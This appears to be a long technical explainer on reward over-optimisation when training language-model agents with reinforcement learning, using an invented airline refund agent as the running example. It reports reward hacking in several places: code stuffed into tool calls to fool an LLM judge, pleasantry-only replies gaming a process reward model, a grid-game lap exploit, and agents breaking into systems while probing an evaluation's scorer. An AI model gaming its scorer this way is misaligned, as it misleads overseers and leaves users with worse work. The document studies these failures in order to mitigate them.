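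A held-out judge, one not used in training, can still share the training judge's errors. Suppose each judge's score is the sum of the true score, an error common to both judges and an error of its own, all independent and normally distributed with equal variances. When the training judge's score rises by 3, the true score, the common error and that judge's own error each rise by 1 on average. The held-out judge's score then rises by 2 on average, twice the real improvement. If the common error grows faster than the true score falls, the held-out judge's score will rise while the agent gets worse.

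Mahmoud and colleagues found such an error in the rubrics. Even when the model was trained with the stronger judge, judges with the rubrics preferred its answers, while judges without them preferred the original model's. The rubrics mostly rewarded completeness, and the trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. Using three judges from different companies did not protect against this, because all three used the same rubrics.

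Judges can also share training data or depend on the same evidence. If both of the airline's judges read only the agent's messages, a false claim of success can fool both. The airline's best held-out check is therefore one that works differently from the training score, such as a before-and-after comparison of bookings and payment records. No program can check the wording of messages, so staff can assess it in a few dozen attempts at each stage of training, without seeing either score. The airline should also keep testing the held-out judge, because its errors may change as the agent changes.

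### Plotting, reading and stopping

At regular intervals, the airline runs the agent on a fixed set of requests that it never uses for training. It then plots the training score and held-out success against d, the square root of the KL divergence. The airline estimates this divergence with the average log ratio per transcript, described in the section on likelihood. Using d makes runs with different learning rates easier to compare. But long attempts accumulate more KL than short ones, so a value of d from a one-message task is of little use for interpreting a twelve-step task.

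The set of requests has to be large enough to detect a fall in the success rate. With 800 requests and a success rate near 80%, the difference between two checks has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so a drop of 4 points is unlikely to be chance. With 100 requests, the standard error is nearly 6 points. Using the same requests in both checks usually makes the standard error smaller than these figures.

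At each check, someone should read the attempts with the highest training scores and those on which the training score and the held-out check disagree most. Attempts that exploit scoring errors collect at the top of the ranking, so reading twenty from there will usually reveal more than reading twenty at random. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for agents in changing environments, describes an agent trained on search tasks that learned to put increasingly complicated code into its tool calls, which caused the LLM judge to pass failed attempts. Anyone reading those attempts would have noticed the code. The researchers stopped the exploit by adding a check on style.

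The airline should write down its stopping rule before the run begins, when nobody yet has a rising score to defend. One such rule is to stop when held-out success has been at least 4 points below its best value at two checks in a row, and then return to the best saved version. Applied to an invented run, it works like this:

| Step | d | Training score | Held-out success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.45 | 61% |
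| 50 | 1.0 | 0.58 | 70% |
| 100 | 1.9 | 0.66 | 77% |
| 150 | 2.8 | 0.72 | 80% |
| 200 | 3.8 | 0.77 | 79% |
| 250 | 4.7 | 0.81 | 75% |
| 300 | 5.6 | 0.84 | 72% |

The rule stops the run at step 300 and restores the version from step 150. The airline has wasted 150 steps of computation, but no customer has dealt with the worse agent. Waiting for a second low result makes it less likely that the rule stops a run because of chance, but a long temporary dip can still trigger it. In another of Choudhury's runs, success fell from 64% to 32% before recovering, and this rule might have ended that run too early. If success drops while d is still small and the top-scoring attempts don't appear to exploit the reward model, a noisy reward model is a more likely cause than over-optimisation, and the airline could retrain the reward model before starting again.

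Choosing the version with the highest score also favours versions that scored well by chance. If twenty saved versions were equally good and each score had an independent error of 1.4 points, the best would appear, on average, about 2.6 points better than it was. The airline should therefore measure the chosen version again, on requests not used to choose it, and report that score.

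## Limiting over-optimisation

A stopping rule saves the best version of the agent but can't improve on it. To keep improving the agent with longer training, a developer can limit how far the policy moves from its starting point, discount suspiciously high scores, update the reward model during training, or replace the reward model with a program that does the scoring. A KL penalty, which does the first of these, is the easiest to try because it needs only a frozen copy of the starting policy.

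### Staying close to the starting policy

The KL-penalised objective from the first section is the average proxy score minus λ times the KL divergence. The penalty keeps the agent's attempts close to the kind on which the reward model is most reliable. Running the frozen copy takes extra time and memory, and the penalty limits good changes as well as bad ones.

*GARDO* (2025), a paper on training image generators, spells out a limit of this method. For any two outputs A and B, the best policy under the objective satisfies

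P(A) ÷ P(B) = [P₀(A) ÷ P₀(B)] × e^((score of A − score of B)/λ)

where P₀ is the probability under the starting policy. If A and B start out equally likely, the proxy score alone decides between them. In the first section's example, the plain message was 24.5 times as likely as the gushing one at the start and scored 0.10 less, so the gushing message overtakes it only when λ falls below about 0.031. Had the two started level, the gushing message would have led at every λ. A KL penalty therefore protects the airline against tricks that its starting policy rarely produces, but not against flattery that it already writes often.

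Gao and colleagues found that the penalty acts like stopping training early. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports that, with an ordinary reward model, a policy trained with the penalty did much better against human-written responses than one trained without it. The two findings are compatible if the run without a penalty went on too long.

### Errors that a KL penalty can't contain

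Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that a KL penalty can fail completely when the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of a value above t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t. If the starting policy's scores are heavy-tailed, there are policies with arbitrarily high average scores and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting policy.

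The proof makes extreme scores slightly more common. Suppose the starting policy's scores average zero, and the new policy scores above t with probability 1/t. Those attempts add at least one point to the average, whatever t is. Their cost in KL depends on how rare they were before:

| t | New share of attempts above t | KL if the old share was 1/t³ (heavy tail) | KL if the old share was e^(−t) (light tail) |
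|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.37 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.08 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.01 | 0.99 |

With the heavy tail, the agent can gain the same point for an ever smaller penalty by exploiting the scorer less often but more extremely. In the last row, 999 attempts in 1,000 are no better than before, so customers gain nothing from the higher score. With the light tail, gaining the point always incurs a penalty of close to one nat.

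Kwa and colleagues also prove that loosening the penalty raises the true score without limit if the true score has no upper limit and the error and the true score are independent and both light-tailed.

They then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and found little sign of them. Scores from one model, Starling 7B-alpha, looked roughly normally distributed across 16,000 texts written by a chat model, though its scores for random tokens were harder to classify. An automated search found texts with higher scores, but they were so improbable that writing the best of them 1% of the time would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by less than 0.03.

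Over-optimisation still occurs with light-tailed reward models. Kwa and colleagues attribute this to errors that aren't independent of an answer's quality. Features that fool the reward model may also make an answer worse. Their theorem shows that disastrous policies with a low KL divergence exist, but it doesn't show that training will find one.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, propose penalising a different measure, the Rényi divergence. One version of it is

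log of the average of [P(text under the trained policy) ÷ P(text under the starting policy)]

over texts that the trained policy writes. KL averages the logarithm of this ratio. The Rényi version averages the ratio itself, so a text that has become a million times as likely can dominate the result. For the heavy-tailed column of the table, the Rényi cost rises from 2.4 to 4.6 and then 6.9 nats as the scores get more extreme. The paper proves that a fixed Rényi budget limits the gain in average score, although the proof covers heavy tails somewhat lighter than the one in the table.

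To test this, Zhang, Li and colleagues raised a reward model's scores to the sixth, eighth or tenth power to make them heavy-tailed. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO and tracked its score on a stronger reward model not used in training. Under a KL penalty, the stronger model's score rose and then collapsed while the proxy score generally kept rising. Under Rényi penalties, the stronger model's score typically rose and levelled off. Some of this benefit may come from a stronger penalty, because both penalties had the same multiplier and these Rényi divergences are never smaller than the KL divergence. The airline has little reason to switch to a Rényi penalty unless its scores contain extreme outliers.

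### Combining several reward models

An attempt that gets an undeservedly high score from one reward model may not get one from another. Coste, Anwar and colleagues explored combining several models' scores in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023). A developer can use the lowest score instead of the mean, or subtract a penalty for the scores' variance from the mean.

Suppose the airline has three reward models. The zero point of a reward model is arbitrary, so before taking the minimum of the three scores, the airline shifts each model's scores so that the starting policy's messages average zero. Otherwise the minimum would mostly come from whichever model had the lowest zero point.

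| Attempt | Model A | Model B | Model C | Mean | Minimum | Mean − variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct refund | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.09 |
| Odd phrase that only A overrates | 5.0 | −0.4 | −0.1 | 1.5 | −0.4 | −4.64 |
| False claim of payment that all three overrate | 2.4 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 2.4 | 2.1 | 2.34 |

The mean ranks the odd phrase above the correct refund, while the minimum and the variance penalty put the correct refund ahead. But all three methods rank the false claim highest, because the models all give it a high score.

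Later work suggests that such shared errors are a serious problem. They affected both Choudhury's group of reward models and Mahmoud and colleagues' panel of judges (see the previous section). The airline would probably gain more from giving its scorers different evidence, such as the message for one and the payment log for another, than from training more copies on the same comparisons. Three models also cost about three times as much to run, and if the lowest score is the one used, a single unfairly low score can mark down a good attempt.

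A single reward model can also be trained to avoid overrating unfamiliar responses. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* takes this approach and concludes that a policy trained with such a model needs no KL penalty.

### Capping the score

A cap replaces every score above a chosen level with that level. Kwa and colleagues point out that a bounded score prevents catastrophic Goodhart. A cap also protects the other attempts in a group. Suppose a scoring error gives one of eight attempts 100 points, while three good attempts score 1 and four bad ones score 0. GRPO then gives these advantages:

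| | Overrated attempt | Good attempts | Bad attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | +2.65 | −0.36 | −0.39 |
| Scores capped at 1 | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 |

Capping the proxy score lets training reinforce the good attempts, which it would otherwise discourage almost as much as the bad ones. But training reinforces the overrated attempt just as strongly as the good ones, so the model still has an incentive to use an exploit, though no incentive to make it more extreme.

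To choose the cap, the airline can sort attempts by score, measure true success in each band, and set the cap where success stops rising. Similar reasoning lay behind the cap on the Turing reward for simulated customers. The cap has to apply to each attempt. Kwa and colleagues warn that bounding only the average score can backfire when there is a KL penalty. Once raising the average adds almost nothing to the reward, the policy does best by reducing its KL divergence, and rare, extreme exploits keep the average up with the least divergence.

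Capping rewards does harm when extreme outcomes matter. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which would have no reason to consider huge gains or losses if its reward were capped. Similarly, if the airline's lowest possible score is −1, an agent that pays out $18,000 by mistake may score no worse than one that overpays by $18.

### Taking the worst step instead of the sum

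With a process reward model, the usual way to judge a step is to add up the scores from that step to the end of the attempt. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, blame this sum for much of the reward hacking that such models cause. Their method, PURE, finds the worst step in the attempt and gives its score to that step and every step before it. Steps after the worst one get zero. (In practice they use a smooth approximation.)

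Invented scores for three of the airline agent's attempts show how an agent could exploit either rule:

| Attempt | Step scores | Sum | Worst step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct refund | 0.6, 0.4, 0.7, 0.3 | 2.0 | 0.3 |
| Six planning steps, then the wrong refund | 0.5 six times, −0.8 | 2.2 | −0.8 |
| Only "Thank you" | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Summing the step scores favours the wrong refund, because the scores for harmless planning outweigh the mistake. Scoring by the worst step favours the empty reply, as it did in the experiment by Tiwari and colleagues.

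Cheng and colleagues saw both failures when they trained models on about 8,000 mathematics problems. With the sum, training collapsed at step 25, and the model had learned to plan without solving anything. By step 80, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average score on five tests had fallen to about 30, from 39.5 before training. With the worst-step rule, training stayed stable for more than 200 steps and reached a given accuracy in about 30% of the steps needed when training on checked final answers.

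Around step 270, however, the model began to reply with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. The reward model reads from left to right, so when it scores a pleasantry it has no information about whether a solution will follow. Every run that relied on the process reward model alone eventually failed in this way. Adding checked answers for a tenth of the problems prevented it:

| Training score | Average on five tests |
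|---|---|
| None | 39.5 |
| Checked answers | 48.3 |
| Worst step | 49.3 |
| Worst step, plus checked answers for 10% of problems | 53.3 |

Almost all of the last row's lead comes from one small test, AMC23, where accuracy rose from 60.0% with the worst step alone to 82.5% with the combination. On the other four tests, the combination was only 0.6 points ahead. But it also came first with two other base models, by 2 to 3 points. All these figures come from the best version saved during each run, so they don't show any later decline.

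### Searching with an unreliable scorer

A developer can also discount scores without training anything, in guided search like that used by Xi and colleagues, which continues only the partial attempts that a process reward model scores highest. In *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, Joo and Klabjan (2026) analyse how this search goes wrong. The more hopeless partial attempts there are, the more likely it is that one of them gets a high score by luck. The search can't recover once it has dropped every promising attempt. If there is a 5% chance of this happening at each of twelve steps, the search has only a 54% chance of still having a promising attempt at the end.

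Their alternative, maximin search, keeps the set of partial attempts with the highest value of

sum of scores − B × √(sum of similarities within the set)

B reflects how large the scorer's errors might be. The sum of similarities counts each attempt's similarity to itself as 1 and each pair twice. If similar attempts have similar scoring errors, the penalty equals the largest total error the set could contain, so the search maximises the set's worst-case total score.

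Suppose the search has to keep two of three attempts, with B = 0.3. Two of the attempts are nearly identical and score 0.90 and 0.89, and the third is unrelated and scores 0.80. The nearly identical pair is worth 1.79 − 0.3 × √4 = 1.19. The pair scoring 0.90 and 0.80 is worth 1.70 − 0.3 × √2 = 1.28, so the search keeps that pair.

Joo and Klabjan tested the method with two small language models and the smaller Skywork reward model that Tiwari and colleagues had easily fooled. Maximin search was best or tied for best in 14 of 16 comparisons and added only about 0.3% to the running time. It beat ordinary guided search by 0.6 to 4.4 percentage points on MATH-500. The paper's headline gain of 17–35% is relative, and much of it comes from the 30-question AIME tests, where accuracy was very low. In one case, accuracy doubled when the average number of problems solved rose from 1.3 to 2.7.

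These experiments covered only mathematics, where trying sixteen continuations has no consequences. The airline could search over draft messages in the same way, but not over real payments.

### Retraining the reward model during the run

The methods so far are meant to limit the damage from the reward model's errors without correcting them. A developer can also correct the errors as the agent finds them by retraining the reward model on the agent's current attempts. PRIME, the method in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui et al., 2025), does this continuously.

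PRIME uses the kind of log-ratio reward model that Yuan and colleagues developed, which is trained on final outcomes but can score individual steps within an attempt. According to a survey by Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, the reward model scores every token in the current batch of attempts at each training step. PRIME also labels each attempt right or wrong and updates the reward model with these labels. The reward model therefore keeps learning from the behaviour it scores, and nobody has to label the individual steps.

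PRIME needs an outcome label for every attempt. With 64 requests per training step and eight attempts at each, a run of 300 steps needs 153,600 labels. A program can supply them with almost no effort, but the airline's staff can't. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) notes that PRIME works only on tasks with binary outcomes, which rules out graded judgements of tone. For those, the airline could pause the run a few times to collect new comparisons, much as Choudhury collected fresh attempts between rounds.

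Cui and colleagues report that PRIME improved a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model by 15.1% on average across several reasoning tests. Much of that gain may come from the outcome labels. Cheng and colleagues compared the PRIME model with their own, which was trained from the same base on checked answers alone. The PRIME model averaged 48.9 on the five mathematics tests, and theirs averaged 48.3. The comparison is rough because the training recipes also differed in other ways.

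Retraining the reward model can't correct a mistake in the labels. If the airline's program passes attempts that never start the payment, PRIME will train the reward model to favour the steps in those attempts.

### Replacing the reward model with a check

If a program can label every attempt, a developer may not need a reward model. The Chinese company DeepSeek took this approach in January 2025 with R1-Zero, a reasoning model trained with rule-based checks. According to Cheng and colleagues, DeepSeek warned in its report that neural reward models can lead to reward hacking, and listed process reward models among its unsuccessful attempts.

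People can read and repair a check's fixed rules, and its results don't become less reliable just because an attempt is unlike some training set. But a check is still a proxy, and an agent can exploit whatever its rules leave out. In one of Cheng and colleagues' runs, the program that compared final answers began to pass long, highly repetitive solutions, and training collapsed within five updates. Giving such solutions a score of zero hardly helped, because the model learned to repeat itself in ways that the repetition detector missed.

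In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) studied the problem in small grid games where the agent receives a visible score and a separate hidden score measures what the designer wanted. In Boat Race, the agent earns points for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction, but the designer wants it to complete laps. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters using GRPO and a small KL penalty. The models learned to step on and off a single arrow tile. At the two largest sizes, the visible score rose to about 22 while the hidden score ended near zero, compared with roughly 50 for completing laps. The models scored poorly on both measures before training, so the gap came from training.

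There was no learned reward model, so retraining it or combining it with others was not an option. Çağatan and Zhao tried giving credit for individual steps in another game and saw the same exploit. Prompts that encouraged exploration only delayed it. A bonus for more random choices had no effect at a low setting and made the model incoherent at a high one. Çağatan and Zhao think the models settled on the first rewarding behaviour they found and never tried the intended one, so training could not reinforce it.

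One weakness of the study is that its prompts didn't state the goal, so the visible score was the models' main evidence of what to do. When the researchers told a larger, untrained model to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9 to 22. They didn't report whether stating the goal would have prevented the exploit during training.

More capable agents may also investigate how they are scored. During one security evaluation, AI agents broke into another company's systems. METR examined the incident and concluded in August 2026 that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked. An agent being trained should therefore have no access to the scoring program or the records the program relies on, except through the actions it would have in normal use.

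The airline's choice between a check and a learned score depends on what it wants to measure. The booking system records the cancellation, the refund amount and the payment, so a program should check those. Only a person or a model can judge whether the message is clear and polite. The airline can combine the two by giving zero to any attempt that fails the check and using the reward model only to rank attempts that pass, so that a polite message can't make up for a wrong refund.

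To stop GRPO from magnifying small differences in the learned score when all eight attempts pass, the airline can skip dividing by the group's standard deviation and cap the learned part of the score. If it can't check every attempt, Cheng and colleagues' results suggest that checking even a tenth of the requests is worthwhile.

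## Giving the agent written feedback as well as, or instead of, a score

Suppose the airline's agent reads the fare rules in step 3 and then refunds the full $240. An LLM judge could score the attempt 0.4 and also write, "The refund ignored the fare rule checked in step 3." Under GRPO, the score affects every token of the attempt in the same way, whereas the comment identifies one mistake and implies how to fix it. Many judges write such an analysis before they give a score, but the training software then discards it.

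### What a single number can express

In 2004, the reinforcement learning pioneer Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number received over time. Silver and colleagues argued in 2021 that intelligence can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward, and Vamplew and colleagues replied in 2022 that a single number is not enough.

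Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out what a goal must be like for Sutton's hypothesis to hold. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between possible histories, or between gambles over histories, since chance affects what happens. A reward that depends only on the latest step can express the goal if and only if the preferences meet five conditions:

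- Completeness: of any two options, one is better or they are equally good.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: mixing A and B with the same chance of C doesn't change which is better.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by γ, a number from 0 to 1 that depends only on that step.

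The last condition rules out goals such as "send the customer exactly one confirmation". Sending a confirmation is better than not sending one, but the preference reverses if the agent has already sent one, and multiplying by γ can't reverse a preference. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) also proves that there are tasks that no reward of this kind can express. A judge that reads the airline's whole transcript avoids the problem because it can count the confirmations. For a score on a complete attempt, the first four conditions are enough.

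Reasonable goals can also break those four. For example, the airline might want customers to be as satisfied as possible, provided that overpayments average no more than $5 per request.

| Agent | Satisfied customers | Mean overpayment |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | $4 |
| B | 90% | $8 |
| C | 50% | $0 |
| A and C, half the requests each | 55% | $2 |
| B and C, half the requests each | 70% | $4 |

A is better than B because B breaks the limit. But B and C together stay within the limit and satisfy more customers than A and C together. This violates independence, so no average score can rank all of these options correctly. Bowling and colleagues give an abstract version of this example.

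The airline might also refuse to say how many polite messages would make up for one wrong refund. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis must exclude goals whose parts can't be compared or put on a common scale. A defender of the hypothesis can reply that an agent has to make such trade-offs anyway, and that a score at least makes them explicit.

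A score that expresses a goal perfectly may still be hard to learn from. Razin and colleagues proved that a reward model can rank every output correctly and still take arbitrarily long to improve the agent. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) argues that researchers have used rewards largely because they are convenient for planning and learning algorithms, rather than because of the range of goals they can express.

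### How much faster words can be

Xu, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, analyse a learner that gets written comments and never sees its reward. The learner considers many hypotheses, each a description of the task that determines which actions earn reward and which comments they attract. For the airline's agent, one hypothesis might be "cancellation fees come off the refund". The analysis makes three assumptions:

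- The learner can work out what reward an action would earn if a given hypothesis were true.
- It can measure how well a hypothesis fits a comment, and the true hypothesis is among those it considers.
- The feedback is unbiased, meaning that on average no false hypothesis fits the comments better than the true one.

Their algorithm, HELiX, discards hypotheses that fit the comments poorly. If one action is best under every remaining hypothesis, HELiX takes it. Otherwise it takes the action with the highest reward under the most optimistic remaining hypothesis. Xu and colleagues prove that, leaving out logarithmic factors in T, its regret is at most proportional to

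T^(3/4) × (log N)^(1/4) × √D

Regret is the total reward lost compared with always taking the best action. T is the number of attempts, and N is the number of meaningfully different hypotheses. D, the transfer eluder dimension, is roughly the length of the longest series of actions in which each action's reward can still be surprising after feedback on the earlier ones. The bound grows more slowly than T, so the average loss per attempt shrinks towards zero as T grows. The bound on that average halves when the number of attempts increases sixteenfold.

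D depends heavily on what the comments contain. Xu and colleagues calculate it for a learner that has to find the one correct sequence of L steps, with S options at each step. The right-hand column shows the values their formulas give, without constant factors, for L = 12 and S = 4.

| Feedback | D grows with | Twelve steps, four options |
|---|---|---|
| Whether every step is correct | S^L | 16.8 million |
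| Which step is the first wrong one | S × L | 48 |
| What the first wrong step should have been | L | 12 |
| The whole correct sequence | constant | 1 |

The largest saving, from 16.8 million to 48, doesn't require words, because the position of the first wrong step is a number from 1 to 12. It helps because the learner knows what the number refers to, whereas GRPO would use it only to set the size of an update. The example also favours detailed feedback by assuming that the learner starts with no idea which options are right. The airline's agent already succeeds in two of eight attempts, so a pass/fail score gives it far more information than it gives the learner in the example.

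Xu and colleagues also prove that learning from comments is no harder than learning from reward if the comments distinguish everything that the reward would. They tested a practical version of HELiX on the games Battleship and Minesweeper, using Claude Sonnet 3.5 without changing its weights. HELiX earned more reward than the same model reasoning once and acting on its conclusion. They did not compare HELiX with a model trained on scores.

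### Training an agent to earn a particular comment

Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, train a model directly on comments. The model writes several responses to each task, and a second model comments on them. The training software then puts each comment in front of its task and trains the model, by ordinary imitation, to write the response that received the comment. Bad responses are useful too, because the model learns which comments they receive. When using the trained model, the developer puts a favourable comment such as "correct and clear" in front of every task.

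Luo and colleagues call this a feedback-conditional policy. If the model learns perfectly, it follows Bayes' rule:

P(response given task and comment) ∝ P₀(response given task) × P(comment given task and response)

Here P₀ is the probability under the starting policy. In a second stage, each task begins with a favourable comment, and the model's responses receive new comments. The model then trains on the new comments, which may be less favourable.

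The experiments tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B. GPT-5-nano wrote a comment and a score for each response in a single reply, so the model trained on comments and the model trained with GRPO had the same judge.

| Training | Five mathematics tests | Three general reasoning tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0 | 38.7 |
| Imitating correct responses | 30.4 | 44.6 |
| Imitating correct responses, then GRPO | 37.1 | 47.5 |
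| GRPO | 38.4 | 43.9 |
| Comments, first stage | 28.8 | 43.5 |
| Comments, both stages | 38.7 | 47.8 |

Comments did about as well as the best score-based method on each set of tests. Despite the paper's title, the researchers used correctness labels and scores to prepare the data. They kept only problems that the model sometimes solved and sometimes failed, picked one correct and one incorrect response to each, and used the scores to select the favourable comments.

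The trained model learned what the comments meant. It solved 68.5% of the problems in MATH500 with a wholly favourable comment before the task, and 17.1% with a wholly unfavourable one. When the comment praised the solution but mentioned unnecessary code, 74.3% of the model's responses contained code, compared with 22.7% under the wholly favourable comment. The airline should therefore check its favourable comments for incidental remarks, because the agent may reproduce what they describe.

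Comments don't have to come from experts. In a smaller set-up, accuracy was 32.8% with casual comments like an ordinary user's and 35.3% with comments like a professional reviewer's. The airline's customers already write plenty of casual comments, but GPT-5-nano wrote both kinds in the experiment, and it may understand mathematics better than customers understand fare rules.

### Turning comments into lessons

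A comment on one attempt may help little with the next request. In *LLM-as-a-Coach* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a feedback model turns its assessment of each response into general lessons. For the airline, a lesson might be "Before stating a refund, subtract every fee in the fare rules." The lessons go into the prompt of a teacher model, which is usually a frozen copy of the starting policy. The agent then trains to match the teacher's token probabilities on the agent's own response, as in the on-policy distillation described in the section on likelihood. The agent never sees the lessons, so it doesn't need them after training.

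Suppose the teacher subtracts the fee with probability 0.7 before seeing the lesson and 0.95 after. An agent still at 0.7 then gets a reward for subtracting the fee and a penalty for forgetting it. The teacher is no larger than the agent, and its advantage comes entirely from the lesson.

Ye and colleagues estimate that such feedback can carry thousands of times as much information as a score:

1,024 tokens × log₂ 150,000 ≈ 17,600 bits

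A score from 1 to 10 carries at most 3.3 bits. Ye and colleagues give a larger figure for written feedback, but they acknowledge that it is a theoretical maximum and doesn't measure usable supervision. Reaching it would require every token in a vocabulary of 150,000 to be equally likely at every position, which would produce gibberish. At the 3 bits per token that Ord estimates for most of pre-training, 1,024 tokens would carry about 3,000 bits, and much of that would concern wording. A comment needs only 3.6 bits to identify which one of twelve steps was wrong.

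They trained two models on 7,500 real user requests, with rubrics (lists of criteria) that GPT-4o had written for each request. The feedback came either from a copy of the starting policy or from GPT-4o. The baseline was GRPO on a score from 1 to 10, given by the same feedback model with the same rubrics. Each cell shows the result with scores, then with lessons:

| Model and source of feedback | New requests of the same kind | AlpacaEval | WildBench |
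|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, itself | 79.2 / 80.0 | 37.3 / 40.0 | 18.4 / 21.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, GPT-4o | 80.4 / 80.7 | 38.2 / 37.4 | 19.2 / 22.0 |
| OLMo-3-7B, itself | 76.0 / 77.1 | 45.9 / 50.8 | 42.1 / 47.5 |
| OLMo-3-7B, GPT-4o | 76.8 / 78.2 | 44.7 / 48.5 | 40.3 / 46.2 |

With two further tests included, lessons won 18 of 20 comparisons, tied one and lost one. GPT-4o judged all 20, and it had also written the training rubrics and supplied half of the feedback. Ye and colleagues say a stronger judge found the same trends, but they don't give its scores.

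A smaller experiment suggests that the comments on individual responses contributed only part of the gain. It used a 1.7-billion-parameter model and varied what the teacher saw:

| Training | Score on new requests | Instruction-following accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.8 | 68.0 |
| GRPO on a score | 67.7 | 67.6 |
| One of ten stock suggestions | 66.3 | 68.5 |
| The judge's full critique | 67.9 | 64.6 |
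| The rubric, with no comment on the response | 68.1 | 65.6 |
| General lessons | 68.6 | 68.8 |

Lessons gained 3.8 points, and showing the teacher the rubric alone gained 3.3. Lessons more clearly helped the model keep its ability to follow instructions, which was measured in a separate test. Ye and colleagues explain that critiques and rubrics make the teacher write more like an evaluator, and the agent copies this. A stock suggestion such as "Improve factual accuracy" worked less well than a score from 1 to 10, although both carry 3.3 bits of information.

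### Rewriting the prompt

Comments can also improve an agent without changing its weights. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) runs an agent on a few tasks and gives the transcripts, scores and written feedback to a language model, which rewrites one of the agent's prompts. The feedback can include error messages or a list of failed criteria. If the new prompt scores better on the same tasks, GEPA keeps it and tests it on a larger validation set. It picks the next prompt to revise from those with the best score on at least one validation task, so that it doesn't just keep revising a single early success.

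After a single failed cancellation, this method could add "Subtract the cancellation fee before stating a refund" to the airline agent's prompt. GRPO would need many attempts to make that behaviour more likely.

Agrawal and colleagues compared the two methods on Qwen3-8B, allowing GRPO 24,000 attempts per task:

| Task | No training | GRPO | GEPA | Attempts used by GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (multi-step questions) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
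| HoVer (checking claims) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA (protecting private data) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| AIME-2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

GEPA did best where the agent had to learn a procedure that someone could write down, such as how to phrase a second search after reading the first result. GRPO scored higher than GEPA on competition mathematics, though that test has only 30 problems. Advice in a prompt is less likely to supply the missing skill there. GRPO might have done better with more training, as recent projects have used up to hundreds of thousands of attempts, according to Agrawal and colleagues.

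GEPA still depends on scores. It used most of its attempts to score prompts on the validation set and choose between them, and only 79 to 737 to generate feedback before finding its best prompt. Its advantage doesn't carry over to every task. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (discussed next), the same kind of prompt rewriting did not improve short stories and achieved only a quarter of the possible gain in research plans.

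### Comments that train the scorer

Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, give the comments to the reward model and train the agent on the scores it produces. They aim to make better use of an expert who has time to assess only a small share of the agent's work. They trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories, with Claude Opus 4.1 as the expert. They also trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan AI safety experiments, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the expert.

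In each round, the expert comments on the agent's latest attempts, and the researchers use the comments to update a weaker model that scores attempts during training. They measured success as the share of the possible gain, which they defined as the improvement from training directly on the expert's scores. For the stories, this took on the order of 100,000 assessments. The results for stories were:

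| Scorer | Share of the possible gain | Expert assessments needed |
|---|---|---|
| Weak model, original instructions | 8% | a few, to decide when to stop |
| Weak model, rubrics rewritten in each round | up to 35% | about 50 times fewer |
| Weak model, fine-tuned on expert comments and scores | about 80% | up to 20 times fewer |
| The same, with more expert data | 100% | 3 times fewer |

For the research plans, fine-tuning on the expert's comments and scores achieved the whole gain with a tenth of the assessments.

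To test whether the comments mattered, Ye and Benton trained another story scorer on the expert's scores alone, using as much data as the best version. In every round, the agent over-optimised against it within 200 steps. Each update restored the scorer's agreement with the expert, but only briefly. In a separate test, a scorer trained only on the comments did as well as one trained on both comments and scores. These results are the most direct evidence that comments can delay over-optimisation, although the agent still learned from a numerical score.

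The experiment covers two tasks, with only one or two runs per method. A language model played the expert, and its scores also served as the measure of true success, so the experiment can't reveal the expert's own biases. Even training directly on those scores eventually made the agent's outputs nearly uniform, and the researchers stopped these runs by hand.

### Splitting the score into a rubric

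A rubric lies between a bare score and a comment. The judge marks each criterion separately, which helps it to notice details, and the training software usually adds up the marks:

score = sum of (weight of criterion × 1 if met, 0 if not)

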